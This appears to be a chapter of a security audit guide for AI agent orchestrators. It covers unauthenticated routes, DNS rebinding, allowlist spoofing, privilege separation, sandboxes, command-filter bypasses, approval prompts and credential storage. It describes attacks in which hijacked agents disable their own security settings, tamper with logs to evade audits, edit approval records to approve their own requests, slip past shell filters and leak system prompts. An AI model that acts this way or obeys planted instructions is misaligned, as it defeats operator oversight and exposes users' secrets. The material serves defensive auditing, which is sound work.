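Refusing requests by default doesn't protect a route that belongs on the public list. Langflow lets people publish a workflow, such as a chatbot, for strangers to run, so the route for running it deliberately required no login. But the route also accepted an optional replacement for the stored workflow, and the server ran code contained in the replacement. According to GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), the ordinary route for building a workflow did require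 a login. Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, told The Hacker News, in *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), that requiring a login would break public workflows. The proper fix was to stop accepting the replacement.

Attackers acted on this flaw very quickly. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives the times, which come from honeypots, deliberately vulnerable installations that Sysdig set up to watch attackers:

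| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2026, 20:05 | GitHub publishes the advisory |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attempt to exploit the flaw |
| 18 March, 16:39 | Sustained scanning begins across several honeypots |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying environment variables |

The first attempt came 19 hours and 59 minutes after publication. Sysdig found no separate public exploit code at that point, but the advisory named the route, explained the mechanism and included a demonstration, so attackers had little left to work out. Over 48 hours, Sysdig saw attacks from six internet addresses, some of which probably belonged to the same operator. These attacks hit honeypots, so they show how quickly attackers began looking but not how many real installations were compromised. In the invoice example, the environment variables also hold the developer's key for the model provider.

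Operators had few options that evening. The Hacker News reported that only a development version contained the fix, and Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days. An operator could, however, block the route or take the installation off the public internet within minutes. Of the three controls, reachability is the only one an operator can usually tighten without waiting for the developers, which is a good reason to keep a young project off the internet even when it has a login page. Langflow's record is another reason for caution, since *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2*, an entry in a vulnerability scanner's database, lists another flaw that needed no login, published on 7 October 2026.

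### Requests from the machine itself

Paperclip's other mode is for developers working on their own machines. It listens only on 127.0.0.1 (localhost), the address a computer uses for itself. Other machines can't connect to that address, so Paperclip treated every request there as the administrator's and required no login. This was the third flaw, with a score of 9.6, because the developer's web browser runs on the same machine and runs code from every site the developer visits.

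Browsers limit this with the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one site from reading data from another. The browser tells sites apart by protocol, host name and port, not by IP address. DNS translates host names into IP addresses, and the owner of a name can change its address at any time.

In DNS rebinding, an attacker makes a host name point first to the attacker's own server and later to the visitor's own machine. Because the name stays the same, the browser treats both as one site and lets the page's script exchange data with whatever program is listening locally. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes the browser as a gateway through which strangers reach applications that their owners thought were private. In Paperclip's case, a page could import a company containing a hostile agent and wake the agent, with no action from the developer beyond opening the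 page.

A local program can defend itself by checking the Host header, the field in each request where the browser puts the site's name. A rebound request carries the attacker's host name, so the program can refuse any name it doesn't expect. Paperclip's developers added this check, and NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail*, the entry in the US national vulnerability database, lists the flaw as affecting versions before 0.3.1. They also restricted which adapters an import may use and made it possible to hold imported agents for approval.

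Requiring a login also helps against rebinding, even over an unencrypted connection. The browser treats the local program as part of the attacker's site, so it doesn't send the cookies that would prove the developer had logged in. Encrypted connections also defeat rebinding, because the local program can't present a valid certificate for the attacker's host name.

Rebinding remains a risk, although some developers consider it too unreliable to worry about. Browsers do remember address lookups for a while, and some now restrict requests from public pages to local addresses. But GitHub notes that these protections vary by browser and operating system, that some have known gaps, and that published tools automate the attack. Checking the Host header takes a few lines of code, yet some projects still leave it out. An advisory of 30 July 2026 in GCVE, a vulnerability database, reports that the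 MCP Ruby SDK, a kit for building MCP servers, checked neither the Host header nor the Origin header, which names the site that a request came from.

A web page can sometimes reach a local program without rebinding. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* describes how any page could open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to the OpenClaw gateway on the visitor's machine, because the same-origin policy doesn't block WebSockets. Another report by Oasis Security (2026) found that in early 2026 Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations allowed such connections without a prompt, while Safari blocked them.

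The gateway had a password but limited failed attempts only for remote callers, so a script on the page could try hundreds of passwords per second. Security Affairs' *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* explains that after a correct guess, the script could register itself as a trusted device because the gateway approved local devices automatically. OpenClaw's developers had made both exceptions for convenience, assuming that any local caller was the operator.

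OpenClaw's setup now generates a long random token by default, which is impractical to guess, and the gateway limits failed attempts from browser pages even when they arrive locally. The gateway still automatically approves devices that connect directly over the local address. The documentation now describes loopback reachability as "a trust boundary in its own right", so an auditor should check which people and programs can connect over loopback.

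### Names that senders can change

Many orchestrators also take orders through chat apps, where anyone with an account may be able to message them. OpenClaw uses pairing codes to block unknown senders until the operator approves them. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, an operator can also keep an allowlist of people whose messages the agent accepts. The allowlist handles authorisation, but it works only if the software identifies the sender correctly.

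In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) closely examined 35 chat-channel advisories. In 13 of them, the software had identified people by something they could change themselves. Nextcloud Talk, for example, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can edit. OpenClaw accepted a match on either. If an operator allowed "alice", any other user on the server could change their display name to "alice" and start giving the agent orders.

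Telegram had a slower version of the problem. Its accounts have permanent numeric IDs and optional usernames, and someone else can claim a username after its owner gives it up. An operator who had allowed a friend by username would then be allowing the name's new owner, without having changed any settings.

OpenClaw's tests did not catch this because the developers had treated it as a feature, and one test checked that the agent accepted group messages from people listed by username. The fix removed username matching and reversed the test, which now checks that the agent ignores those messages. Because the fix would otherwise have locked out people whom operators had deliberately approved, a repair tool replaces each Telegram username in the operator's settings with the account's numeric ID.

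Suwansathit and colleagues blame the project's structure more than its individual developers. They argue that one shared function for checking identity would have prevented all 13 flaws. Instead, each of OpenClaw's 15 chat connections checked identity in its own way. A permanent identifier also helps only if the message really came from the chat service, and ten more of the 35 advisories concerned incoming requests that OpenClaw accepted without properly verifying their source.

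Names are easier to read and type than long numbers, and OpenClaw still offers name matching on several services, including Discord and Slack, through settings prefixed with "dangerously". Name matching may be tolerable in a workspace where only an administrator can change names, but elsewhere an auditor should report it as a finding.

An empty allowlist may admit nobody or everybody, and operators tend to assume it admits nobody. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.22 BlueBubbles* (2026) describes a version in which an empty list disabled the restrictions on direct messages in one chat connection. Even a correct list controls only who can trigger the agent. By default, OpenClaw still shows the model quoted messages and thread history from people who aren't on the list, so a sentence planted by a stranger can reach the agent when an approved colleague replies to it.

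### Checking the edge

The auditor starts by using the operating system to list every port on which the orchestrator and its helper programs listen, including MCP servers and anything left over from debugging. A program bound to 127.0.0.1 accepts only local connections, while one bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts them on all the machine's IPv4 addresses. The auditor then scans the machine from outside, because ports published by Docker can bypass the host's firewall rules. The scan covers both IPv4 and IPv6, since IPv6 has its own firewall rules. The operator should be able to give a reason for every open port.

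Next, the auditor sends a request without a login to every route listed in the source code, using a test installation where an unexpected success can do no harm. Any route that accepts the request but isn't on the project's list of public routes is a finding. For public routes, the auditor also checks what a caller can supply, which is where Langflow's flaw was.

The auditor picks the few most dangerous actions, such as adding an agent, changing the command it runs or issuing a key, and finds every way to perform them. Besides the obvious route, there may be an import, a restore from backup, a template or a chat command. Every route to the same action should require the same rights. In Paperclip, the check on import was weaker than the check on direct creation, though the two were fewer than 100 lines apart in the same source file.

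To test whether the local program checks host names, the auditor sends it a request with an invented name in the Host header and opens a WebSocket with an invented site in the Origin header. The program should refuse both, even if it is the developer's dashboard, which no other machine can reach.

For each chat channel, the auditor reads the allowlist and confirms that its entries are permanent identifiers. The auditor can then test this by giving a second account the operator's display name and using it to send the agent a harmless request. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends checking, after every change to how the gateway is exposed, that an authorised connection succeeds and that an unauthorised sender or browser session fails. Both checks are necessary because unauthorised connections also fail when the gateway has crashed.

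The auditor finds out who can approve a new key, device or allowlist entry, and whether people can approve their own requests. Approval should require at least as much authority as the access it grants. A GitHub advisory (2026) describes a version of OpenClaw in which a caller with write permission but no administrator rights could edit the allowlist. OpenClaw separates chat access from ownership, so a person on the allowlist can't change the configuration or approve commands unless the operator also makes them an owner.

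The auditor should count the agents among the possible approvers of new devices. OpenClaw approves a device that connects locally with the right token, so an agent that can run commands on the gateway's machine and read the token could register a device without a person approving it.

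## Privilege separation, sandboxes and guardrails

In a standard installation, little prevents an OpenClaw agent from reading the gateway's token, because the agent's commands run on the same machine as the gateway, usually under the same account. Premise 2 of the argument for a single trust domain is that every component runs with the operator's authority, so no component can enforce a check on another. This is true of many young projects, but their developers chose the arrangement, and operating systems have offered alternatives for decades.

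### What privilege separation is

Privilege separation means splitting software into parts with different rights, so that taking over one part does not give an attacker the rights of the others. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a building block for it, the protected subsystem. This is a group of programs and data that outsiders can use only by calling designated entry points, so a caller cannot change the data directly.

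The classic application is OpenSSH, free software for logging in to remote machines. Its server needs administrator rights for a few jobs, such as checking a password against the password database. In older versions, the process that handled a connection kept those rights the whole time, so a bug in the code that read a stranger's network traffic could give the stranger the entire machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split this process into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child. A login then works as follows:

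1. The monitor starts the child, confines it to an empty folder and gives it a user ID that nothing else uses.
2. The child handles all the network traffic. When it needs to check a password, it sends the monitor a request.
3. The monitor confirms that its rules allow this request at this stage of the login, does the work and returns only the answer. If the child asks for anything else, the monitor shuts down.
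4. Once the monitor accepts the password, it starts a new child that has the rights of the person who logged in and no others.

The child needs its own user ID because operating systems generally let a program interfere with other programs run by the same user. The child never receives the private key that proves the server's identity. It sends data to the monitor, which returns a signature, so someone who takes over the child may be able to request a signature but cannot steal the key.

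Provos and colleagues added privilege separation to OpenSSH by changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000. Logins took practically the same time as before, and about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, then ran without special rights. The separation would have limited the damage from several earlier flaws that had given attackers administrator rights, including one in a compression library that no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also limited the damage from flaws that were unknown when it was designed.

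OpenSSH's privilege separation does not protect users from software that acts on their behalf, because after login the child process can do anything the user can. A coding agent is in the same position as that child process, so an orchestrator that copied the design exactly would still leave all the developer's files open to its agents. For agents, privilege separation is useful only if the part that carries out the model's requests has fewer rights than the developer.

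### Least privilege, sandboxes and separate processes

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the rights their job requires. A program can follow this principle without any internal divisions, but whoever takes it over then gets all its rights. For example, replacing the developer's GitHub token with one that covers only the invoice repository reduces what the five agents can do, but all five still hold the token.

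A sandbox restricts a program from outside, for example by hiding most of the disk or blocking the network. Its main advantage is that nobody has to rewrite the program, but its main weakness is that it has no information about what the program is doing. Provos and colleagues point out that a sandbox around a login server can't detect whether a user has logged in, so it has to permit everything that a logged-in user might need. Similarly, a sandbox that lets an agent push to the invoice repository will allow both a bug fix and a change prompted by a planted sentence.

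Running several processes under one account does not separate their privileges, though an architecture diagram may show them as separate components. Gas Town gives each worker its own terminal session, so a crash in one session need not affect the others. But file permissions are set per account, so each worker can edit the others' files, change the shared settings and usually stop the others' programs.

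The principle of separation of privilege, which is distinct from privilege separation, recommends requiring two keys for a sensitive action. An approval prompt follows this principle when the agent's request is one key and the operator's consent is the other.

### One person, several accounts

Premise 2 fails because one person can own several accounts, containers or machines. In the invoice example, the developer could create a second account on the workstation, give it a copy of the invoice repository and run all the agents' commands there. The dashboard and its settings would stay under the developer's original account. If an agent tried to change those settings, the operating system would block the change, and the agent could not override the block.

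This makes the second account a boundary, a limit enforced by something the constrained party cannot change. A guardrail is a check that reduces mistakes but that the constrained party could get around. A line in the prompt telling agents to leave the settings alone is a guardrail, and so is a check in a program the agents can edit. The same rule can be either, depending on what enforces it.

How much the developer gains depends on where the agents' commands run:

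| Where the commands run | What a hijacked agent can still reach | What is out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes under the developer's account | Everything the developer can reach | Nothing |
| A second account on the workstation | Files open to that account, the internet, programs listening on the local machine | The developer's private files, and the orchestrator's code and settings |
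| A container | Folders that the developer connected to it, and usually the internet | The workstation's other files, if the container's settings are strict |
| A separate machine | Everything on that machine, the internet, and whatever on the developer's network accepts its connections | The workstation's files and programs |

In all four cases, an agent that holds the GitHub token can use it, since GitHub checks the token and not the local account that sent it. Other programs on the same machine are a less obvious gap. Provos and colleagues warned that their privilege separation would not stop a hijacked child process from connecting to other local programs and abusing any that trusted callers because of their address. Many dashboards trust callers this way. If the developer's dashboard requires no password on localhost, an agent running under a second account can still use it to give orders,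 so the second account adds very little protection.

OpenClaw offers a similar split as an option, which is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the gateway stays on the host while commands and file operations run in a sandbox. The documentation describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", though it does limit access to files and processes.

Unsafe settings can also defeat a sandbox. Suwansathit and colleagues assigned 39 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories they studied to the container boundary, 2 of them rated critical and 14 high. In one case, OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker, which runs the containers, without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings, for example through a malicious plugin, could have given the sandbox access to Docker's control channel. A program inside the sandbox could then have used Docker to start a new container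 with full access to the host.

The fix added 691 lines and removed 6. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenClaw had relied entirely on Docker's defaults for isolation. The new code includes a list of host folders that a sandbox may not open. This is much better than no check, but maintainers will have to keep the list up to date.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how well such protections work. They sorted OpenClaw-style agents into four design families and took the project with the most GitHub stars from each. OpenClaw represented the full-featured agents. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation that runs many tools in their own small sandboxes. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines so people can review it. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw in a container, filters network traffic and prevents the agent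 from changing its own configuration.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers reset to a clean saved state before every attack so that nothing left over from one test could affect the next. They used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to record events such as file writes as they occurred, rather than relying on the agent's account. This could catch changes that an agent undid a moment later. The monitor also followed any processes and containers that the agents started.

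The attackers needed little access. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was someone who could send the agent messages, and the other five came through a skill. To test for credential theft, for example, the researchers put a secret in a file in the user's home folder and asked the agent over chat to fetch it. In another test, they told the agent to edit its own configuration file and turn off its security measures. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once. All four agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model.

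For each agent, the table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded. An attack did not apply if, for example, the agent lacked the feature it targeted.

| What the attacks attempted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or newly downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reach the data of other users or skills, or rewrite the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
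| Reach the agent's code, prompt or settings, or secrets on the host | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Message strangers or fetch any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tamper with logs or evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw failed every test. IronClaw and Nanobot each failed seven, but four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and only one did not apply to Nanobot, so Nanobot resisted a larger share. However, the researchers tested Nanobot with its sandbox on, as the project recommends. The sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, so a default installation is weaker than the one in the table.

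### What the sandboxes stopped and what they missed

The sandboxes did best against attacks on the agent's own files and on the host. NemoClaw is OpenClaw with a container around it, which makes the two especially useful to compare. The container and its filter stopped five attacks that succeeded against plain OpenClaw: overwriting the agent's code, listing its environment variables, stealing credentials from the home folder, changing the configuration, and fetching an arbitrary web address. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since NemoClaw received its messages over Telegram and OpenClaw over Matrix, but it shows that operators can get a large benefit without waiting for a project to restructure its code.

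Most of the 11 attacks that still worked on NemoClaw took place inside the container. The container separates the agent from the host, but the agent's memory, skills, logs and conversations are all inside it. One skill could therefore read another's secrets and rewrite the agent's memory. Attackers could also edit the logs, and one user could retrieve what another had told the agent. This last result would not count as a flaw under OpenClaw's assumption that people who share a gateway trust each other.

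Attempts to send unwanted messages also succeeded against all four agents. A sandbox that blocked the chat account entirely would make the assistant useless, so stopping these messages requires a rule about who the agent may contact. None of the four projects enforced such a rule.

Pirch and colleagues also report that minor mistakes let them change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. IronClaw limits its sandboxed tools to a list of permitted web addresses, but a test that fetched an arbitrary address still succeeded. They warn that attackers can avoid a restricted channel by using another one, so a filter has to cover every way out. These gaps are consistent with Hu's finding that isolation was common across 70 agent projects but moderate in strength.

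In all four agents, the code that decided which files the agent could open also had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Pirch and colleagues identify this as a failure of privilege separation. It is equivalent to running OpenSSH's monitor and child as a single process.

### How far the results carry

Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. IronClaw's results hardly changed, with 7 successful attacks for each Gemini model and 6 for GPT-5.5. OpenClaw's results varied much more, with 16 successful attacks for Qwen, 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 for GPT-5.5.

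The paper concludes that the attacks target the agents' architecture rather than the model. The IronClaw figures support this, but the OpenClaw figures show that success can also depend heavily on whether the model cooperates. The figure of 5 for GPT-5.5 is probably too low, because the researchers mostly reused prompts written for Qwen to save money, and a simple prompt injection was enough to get past one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals. When they asked GPT-5.5 for another user's secret through IronClaw, it retrieved the secret and then blacked out part of it in the reply, so the only protection was the model's decision to redact it.

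The "16 of 16" result is best read as showing that nothing in OpenClaw's default installation stopped any of the attacks once the model complied. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials, so the study measured whether each attack was possible, not how often it worked.

The paper lists several other limits. The tests mostly used recommended defaults. A careful user could choose stricter settings, but the paper argues that security should not depend on users having expert knowledge. Each agent used only one chat channel. The 16 attacks were not exhaustive, so an agent that resisted all of them could still be insecure. The tests left out attacks on web dashboards and on pairing, and assumed that the attacker had no direct access to the host. They covered versions from spring 2026, such as OpenClaw 2026.4.15, and the weaknesses were reported to the developers,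 so current versions may do better.

OpenClaw has a reasonable objection to part of the result, because under its trust model a permitted person who asks for a file and receives it has not broken in. The objection applies to the 11 attacks that arrived as messages, provided that only the operator can send messages. It is weaker when the agent reads web pages, email or bug reports, because an attacker could plant a request for the same actions there.

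### Filters that compare the text of commands

Many agent projects try to stop harmful actions with a command filter, which compares each command with a list of permitted or forbidden patterns before the agent runs it. Filters are popular because they are quick to write, need no extra accounts and often catch accidents, such as a model trying to delete the wrong folder.

A filter that checks the text of a command may approve something quite different from what runs. Commands usually go through a shell, a program that interprets a line of text and starts other programs. The shell rewrites the line before running it, for example by filling in the values of variables.

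Suwansathit and colleagues assigned 77 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories to the filter that decides which commands may run. They looked closely at three that the project patched between 22 and 24 February 2026. In the first, the filter and the shell interpreted a line break differently. In the second, the filter recorded approval for a program that can act as many different programs. In the third, the filter did not recognise a shorter spelling of a forbidden option.

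Suwansathit and colleagues trace these three bugs, which the maintainers handled separately, to the assumption that software can tell what a command will do by parsing its text. Adding patterns fixes individual cases but leaves that assumption in place. The researchers recommend that the filter work out how the shell will interpret a command and refuse any it can't interpret with certainty.

The problem isn't specific to OpenClaw. In Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, the security firm surveyed 11 popular open-source agents and found a usable gap between the agent and the shell in 10 of them. It took the filter code from each project, tested it with commands in several disguised forms, and then attacked the complete agents in a test environment with a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes the result as a single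 flaw, but Adversa AI reports four different kinds of failure:

- Three agents had a filter that checked the raw text of the command, and it failed almost completely. In opencode, all 16 test commands got through, and in Goose 22 of 23 did.
- Two split the command into words roughly as the shell does before checking it. This stopped many more attacks, though some still worked if the operator had approved certain common programs.
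- Some had no filter and relied on a person to approve each command. All of these also offered a setting that removed the person.
- Others ran commands in a container by default, which worked well, but they also had a documented "local" mode that ran commands directly on the host with no protection.

Adversa AI states that the attacks worked only if the model followed the injected instruction and the software was running without human approval or outside its container. The first condition depends on the attacker's wording. Adversa AI found that the model refused blunt requests but often treated the same action as routine when it appeared in a project's build instructions. The second condition is common, since automated build systems usually run agents without anyone to approve their commands. In some projects, a settings file inside a stranger's repository could also switch the approvals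 off.

In one of the tests, an attacker contributed a change to a build file that made the ordinary command for running the test suite also delete cloud credentials. The agent, working in automatic mode, ran the command. No check on the command's text could have found the harm, because the deletion was written in the build file.

The eleventh agent, Continue, did best because its filter does not approve commands it can't fully interpret. The filter splits each command as the shell would, checks any commands nested inside it, and asks the user for permission if part of the command will be known only when it runs. It always blocks a short list of destructive commands, whatever the user has permitted. None of the 21 disguised commands that Adversa AI submitted to the filter passed without a request for permission.

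However, this result depends on a person answering the request. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that treats "ask the user" as "go ahead", and in that mode 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. Continue still blocked the commands on its short forbidden list. SC Media's summary that Continue blocked all the bypasses is accurate only for the mode with a person present.

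Adversa AI's best argument against weak filters is that they give operators the confidence to turn off human approval, leaving the filter as the only protection. An auditor should therefore treat a filter as useful against accidents and ask what protects the machine if the filter fails.

### A name approved, a different object used

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) covers a broader version of this problem. Software often checks a name, such as a file path or a command, and later acts on the object that the name refers to. If the name refers to a different object than expected when the software acts, the check has approved the wrong thing. For example, a harmless-looking file name in a project can be a link to a private file elsewhere on the disk.

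Commey built a system that looks up the actual object before deciding. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can do almost nothing except send requests to a broker, a separate program that identifies the file or program concerned, applies the rules and carries out the action. Any program that the broker starts runs in another sandbox under the same rules. Commey tested this and several simpler designs with 74 scripted attacks, assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent completely:

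| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| A list of permitted commands, paths and sites | 66 |
| The same list plus a sandbox around the commands | 56 |
| The broker, with no sandbox around the agent | 12 |
| The broker and both sandboxes | 2 |

The 56 may surprise operators who rely on a command sandbox. That sandbox confined only the programs the agent started, not the agent itself. It let those programs read the whole disk and write any file in the project. In eight attacks, the agent left a file in the project that one of the developer's own tools would later run outside the sandbox. Editors, for example, can start tasks from a project's settings folder.

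Without a sandbox around the agent, the broker stopped none of the ten attacks in which the agent bypassed it. The agent could even edit the broker's records and approve its own request. A separate checking process is therefore a boundary only if the agent cannot bypass it, which is why Provos and colleagues gave the child process its own user ID.

The full system held 14 further attacks for a person to review, so its result assumes the reviewer would reject them. It also interfered with normal work, completing 43 of 46 ordinary operations and only four of seven complete workflows. One workflow failed because the system stops programs from starting other programs, which many build tools need to do. Another needed a Python virtual environment (a self-contained Python setup), whose settings files the system protects. The third used a Git shortcut that commits edited files without a staging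 step, which the system deliberately doesn't support. Both simpler designs completed every operation and workflow. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, tested them on one small Python project, and approximated commercial command sandboxes without running the products. The exact numbers may not transfer to other settings, but the reasons for the failures probably will.

### What an approval covers

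An approval prompt asks the operator to confirm an action before the agent takes it. OpenClaw's trust model describes its approvals for running commands as "guardrails for operator intent" and says they do not isolate hostile users. It recommends sandboxes and separate hosts for strong boundaries. The prompts are off by default, which OpenClaw calls "intentional UX".

The value of an approval depends on which details must stay the same for it to remain valid. OpenClaw binds an approval to the exact request and, where it can, to the local files that the command names directly. It does not try to track everything else that a program might load. If the developer approves running the invoice tests and the test script loads a second file, an agent that can edit that file can change what the approved command does.

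Commey found similar flaws in an early version of the broker, which tied approvals only to the text of the request. After the reviewer approved reading a harmless certificate, the agent could make the same name refer to a file of passwords. The agent could also add a hidden change to a commit the reviewer had already approved. The improved version ties each approval to the object itself, accepts it only once and lets it expire after ten minutes.

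The content of the approval prompt also matters. Commey cites a flaw in six commercial assistants whose approval dialogs displayed a link's name instead of the file it pointed to. Adversa AI found an agent that writes a whole script and asks for approval once, so the operator must accept or reject all of it. An operator can easily approve a long script with one harmful line by mistake.

The agent must not be able to change the record of approvals. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an OpenClaw flaw in which a caller with a stolen gateway token could rewrite the list of approved commands through the same route that ran them. The developers had assumed that anyone allowed to run commands could also be allowed to change the rules for running them. The fix removed the approval settings from that route.

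Even well-designed approval prompts only work if people read them. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which users who see too many prompts start to accept them automatically. Commey's system requested approval 8 times in 46 operations, but a simulated reviewer approved every request, so the experiment did not test how carefully a tired person would read them. Prompts are most useful when they are rare and concern actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a release or deleting a database.

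### Checking the separation

The auditor starts by listing the orchestrator's processes and the account each one runs under. The list should include the control plane, the programs that run the agents' commands, MCP servers and any container software. If they all share one account, the project has no privilege separation, however many processes it has. The auditor also checks each account's other rights. An agent's account that can become administrator without a password, or can control Docker, has full control of the machine.

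The auditor lists the host folders a container can access and checks that the container cannot reach the Docker socket. The container should also have its own network namespace rather than share the host's.

Next, the auditor finds out what an agent can write. On a test installation, the auditor uses the agent's account to try to make a harmless change to each of these:

- the orchestrator's configuration and program code
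- the list of approvals and the rules of any command filter
- logs, skills and the agents' stored memory
- files that the developer's own tools run automatically, such as editor tasks, build files and scripts that run at login

It is best to run these tests from a command line under the agent's account. If the auditor instead asks the agent to make the change and the model declines, this shows only that it declined that time. Any success on the first two lines is a finding, because it means the agent can turn off its own restrictions. An agent may need to write build files for its job, so for those files the auditor checks whether a person reviews the changes before anything runs them.

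The auditor then compares the documentation with a fresh installation. The documentation may describe a sandbox that is off by default, as in OpenClaw and Nanobot, or approvals that disappear in automatic mode, as in Continue's command-line version. The auditor also checks whether a file in a repository can change these settings, because a stranger's code could then turn the protection off. The auditor checks build servers separately because they often run in automatic mode even if the developers' machines don't.

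Finally, the auditor assumes that an attacker has taken over one agent and can run any program under its account. For each protection the project claims, the auditor identifies the process that enforces it and asks whether the agent could change or bypass that process. In the invoice example, the prompt's instructions would fail, and so would a command filter that runs under the developer's account, because the agent could edit the filter. A GitHub rule that lets only the developer change the main branch would also fail if the agents' token carried the developer's rights.

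## Credential handling: where secrets lie and who can use them

An agent that pushes a fix to GitHub has to send a credential. In the invoice example it sends the developer's token, and GitHub treats the request the same whether it comes from the developer, one of the five agents or a thief. Security engineers call this kind of credential a bearer secret, because whoever holds it can use it. The API key for the model provider is also a bearer secret.

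Audit reports often cover the subject in one line, such as "insecure storage of secrets". That line merges four questions:

- Location: where is the secret, counting every copy?
- Access: which processes can read it?
- Scope: what does it permit?
- Lifetime: how long does it keep working, and who can end it sooner?

Fixing one problem with a credential often leaves others in place. Suppose a developer's source code contains a GitHub token that gives access to every repository. If the developer moves the token into a settings file, people who read the code no longer see it. But the agents can still read it, it still gives access to every repository, and it still works until someone revokes it.

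### Location and access

A secret is rarely stored in only one place. For its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, examined what a worm called Shai-Hulud had collected from 6,943 computers in late 2025. Each secret that still worked appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same computer, such as shell profiles, build output and editor settings. The true number is probably higher, because the worm did not search the folders where agents keep their memory.

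Setup instructions can create more copies of a secret. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that not every online service supports OAuth, a standard that lets a program get limited access to an account without the password. Many MCP servers therefore ask the user for a long-term API key, typically in a configuration file. GitGuardian found popular setup guides that put the key in a file that developers commit to version control, or pass it as a command-line argument, which any account on most Linux systems can read while the program is running.

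Who can use a secret depends partly on file permissions. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine healthcare agents before they had zero-trust constraints. One agent's shell startup file held 12 API keys, including a GitHub token. Another agent's configuration file contained all its credentials and had permission mode 664, which lets every account on the machine read the file and the owner's group change it.

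When one program starts another, the new program receives a copy of the first one's environment variables, including any secrets in them, unless configured otherwise. So when an agent runs the invoice tests, the test program and every library it loads receive the model provider's key, which none of them needs. This arrangement is common, since the instructions for many agent frameworks call for keeping keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

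### Why encrypting the file does little

The usual advice is to encrypt the settings file or move the token into the operating system's keychain. Huang (2026) recommends the keychain in *OpenClaw Threat Model* after finding that OpenClaw kept access tokens and API keys in unencrypted files. Encryption protects against someone who gets the file but has no access to the account, such as a thief with a switched-off laptop or a stranger who finds a backup.

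A hijacked agent can run commands under the developer's account, as the orchestrator does, so it can also obtain the key that decrypts the GitHub token. The orchestrator needs this key because GitHub accepts only the token itself, which must be decrypted before the orchestrator can push. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, conclude that a secret is most vulnerable while a program is using it, when encryption on disk does not protect it.

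An agent often doesn't need to find a key, because it can run a program that has access to it. GitHub's command-line program, for example, can store its token in the system keychain, but it also has a command that prints the token. Some keychains release a secret only to the program that stored it, which helps against unrelated malware but not against an agent that can run that program.

Secrets stored in a vault can still be exposed when a server uses them. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) presents a wrapper that fetches a secret from a vault when an MCP server starts and places it in the server's environment variables. This keeps the secret out of a settings file, but while the server runs, other programs under the same account can usually read its environment. The machine also now holds whatever credential opens the vault. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't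 change the secret's scope or lifetime, though a vault can replace its secrets on a schedule.

### Four classes of failure

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes hardware-held keys for agents. Nobody has built the full design yet, but the paper's analysis of past incidents is useful without it. It identifies four classes of failure:

| Class | In the invoice example | Incidents in Ganesan's table that fit |
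|---|---|---|
| Secrets that any local process can read and anyone can use | Every program under the developer's account can copy the token, which works from any computer | Nx, Shai-Hulud, Comment and Control |
| Safeguards inside the process they constrain | An agent can edit the filter that checks its commands | Exploits of several coding agents, Comment and Control |
| Scope that is too broad | A token for correcting a date can rewrite every repository | GitHub MCP |
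| Missing attribution | GitHub records the agents' pushes under the developer's name | None |

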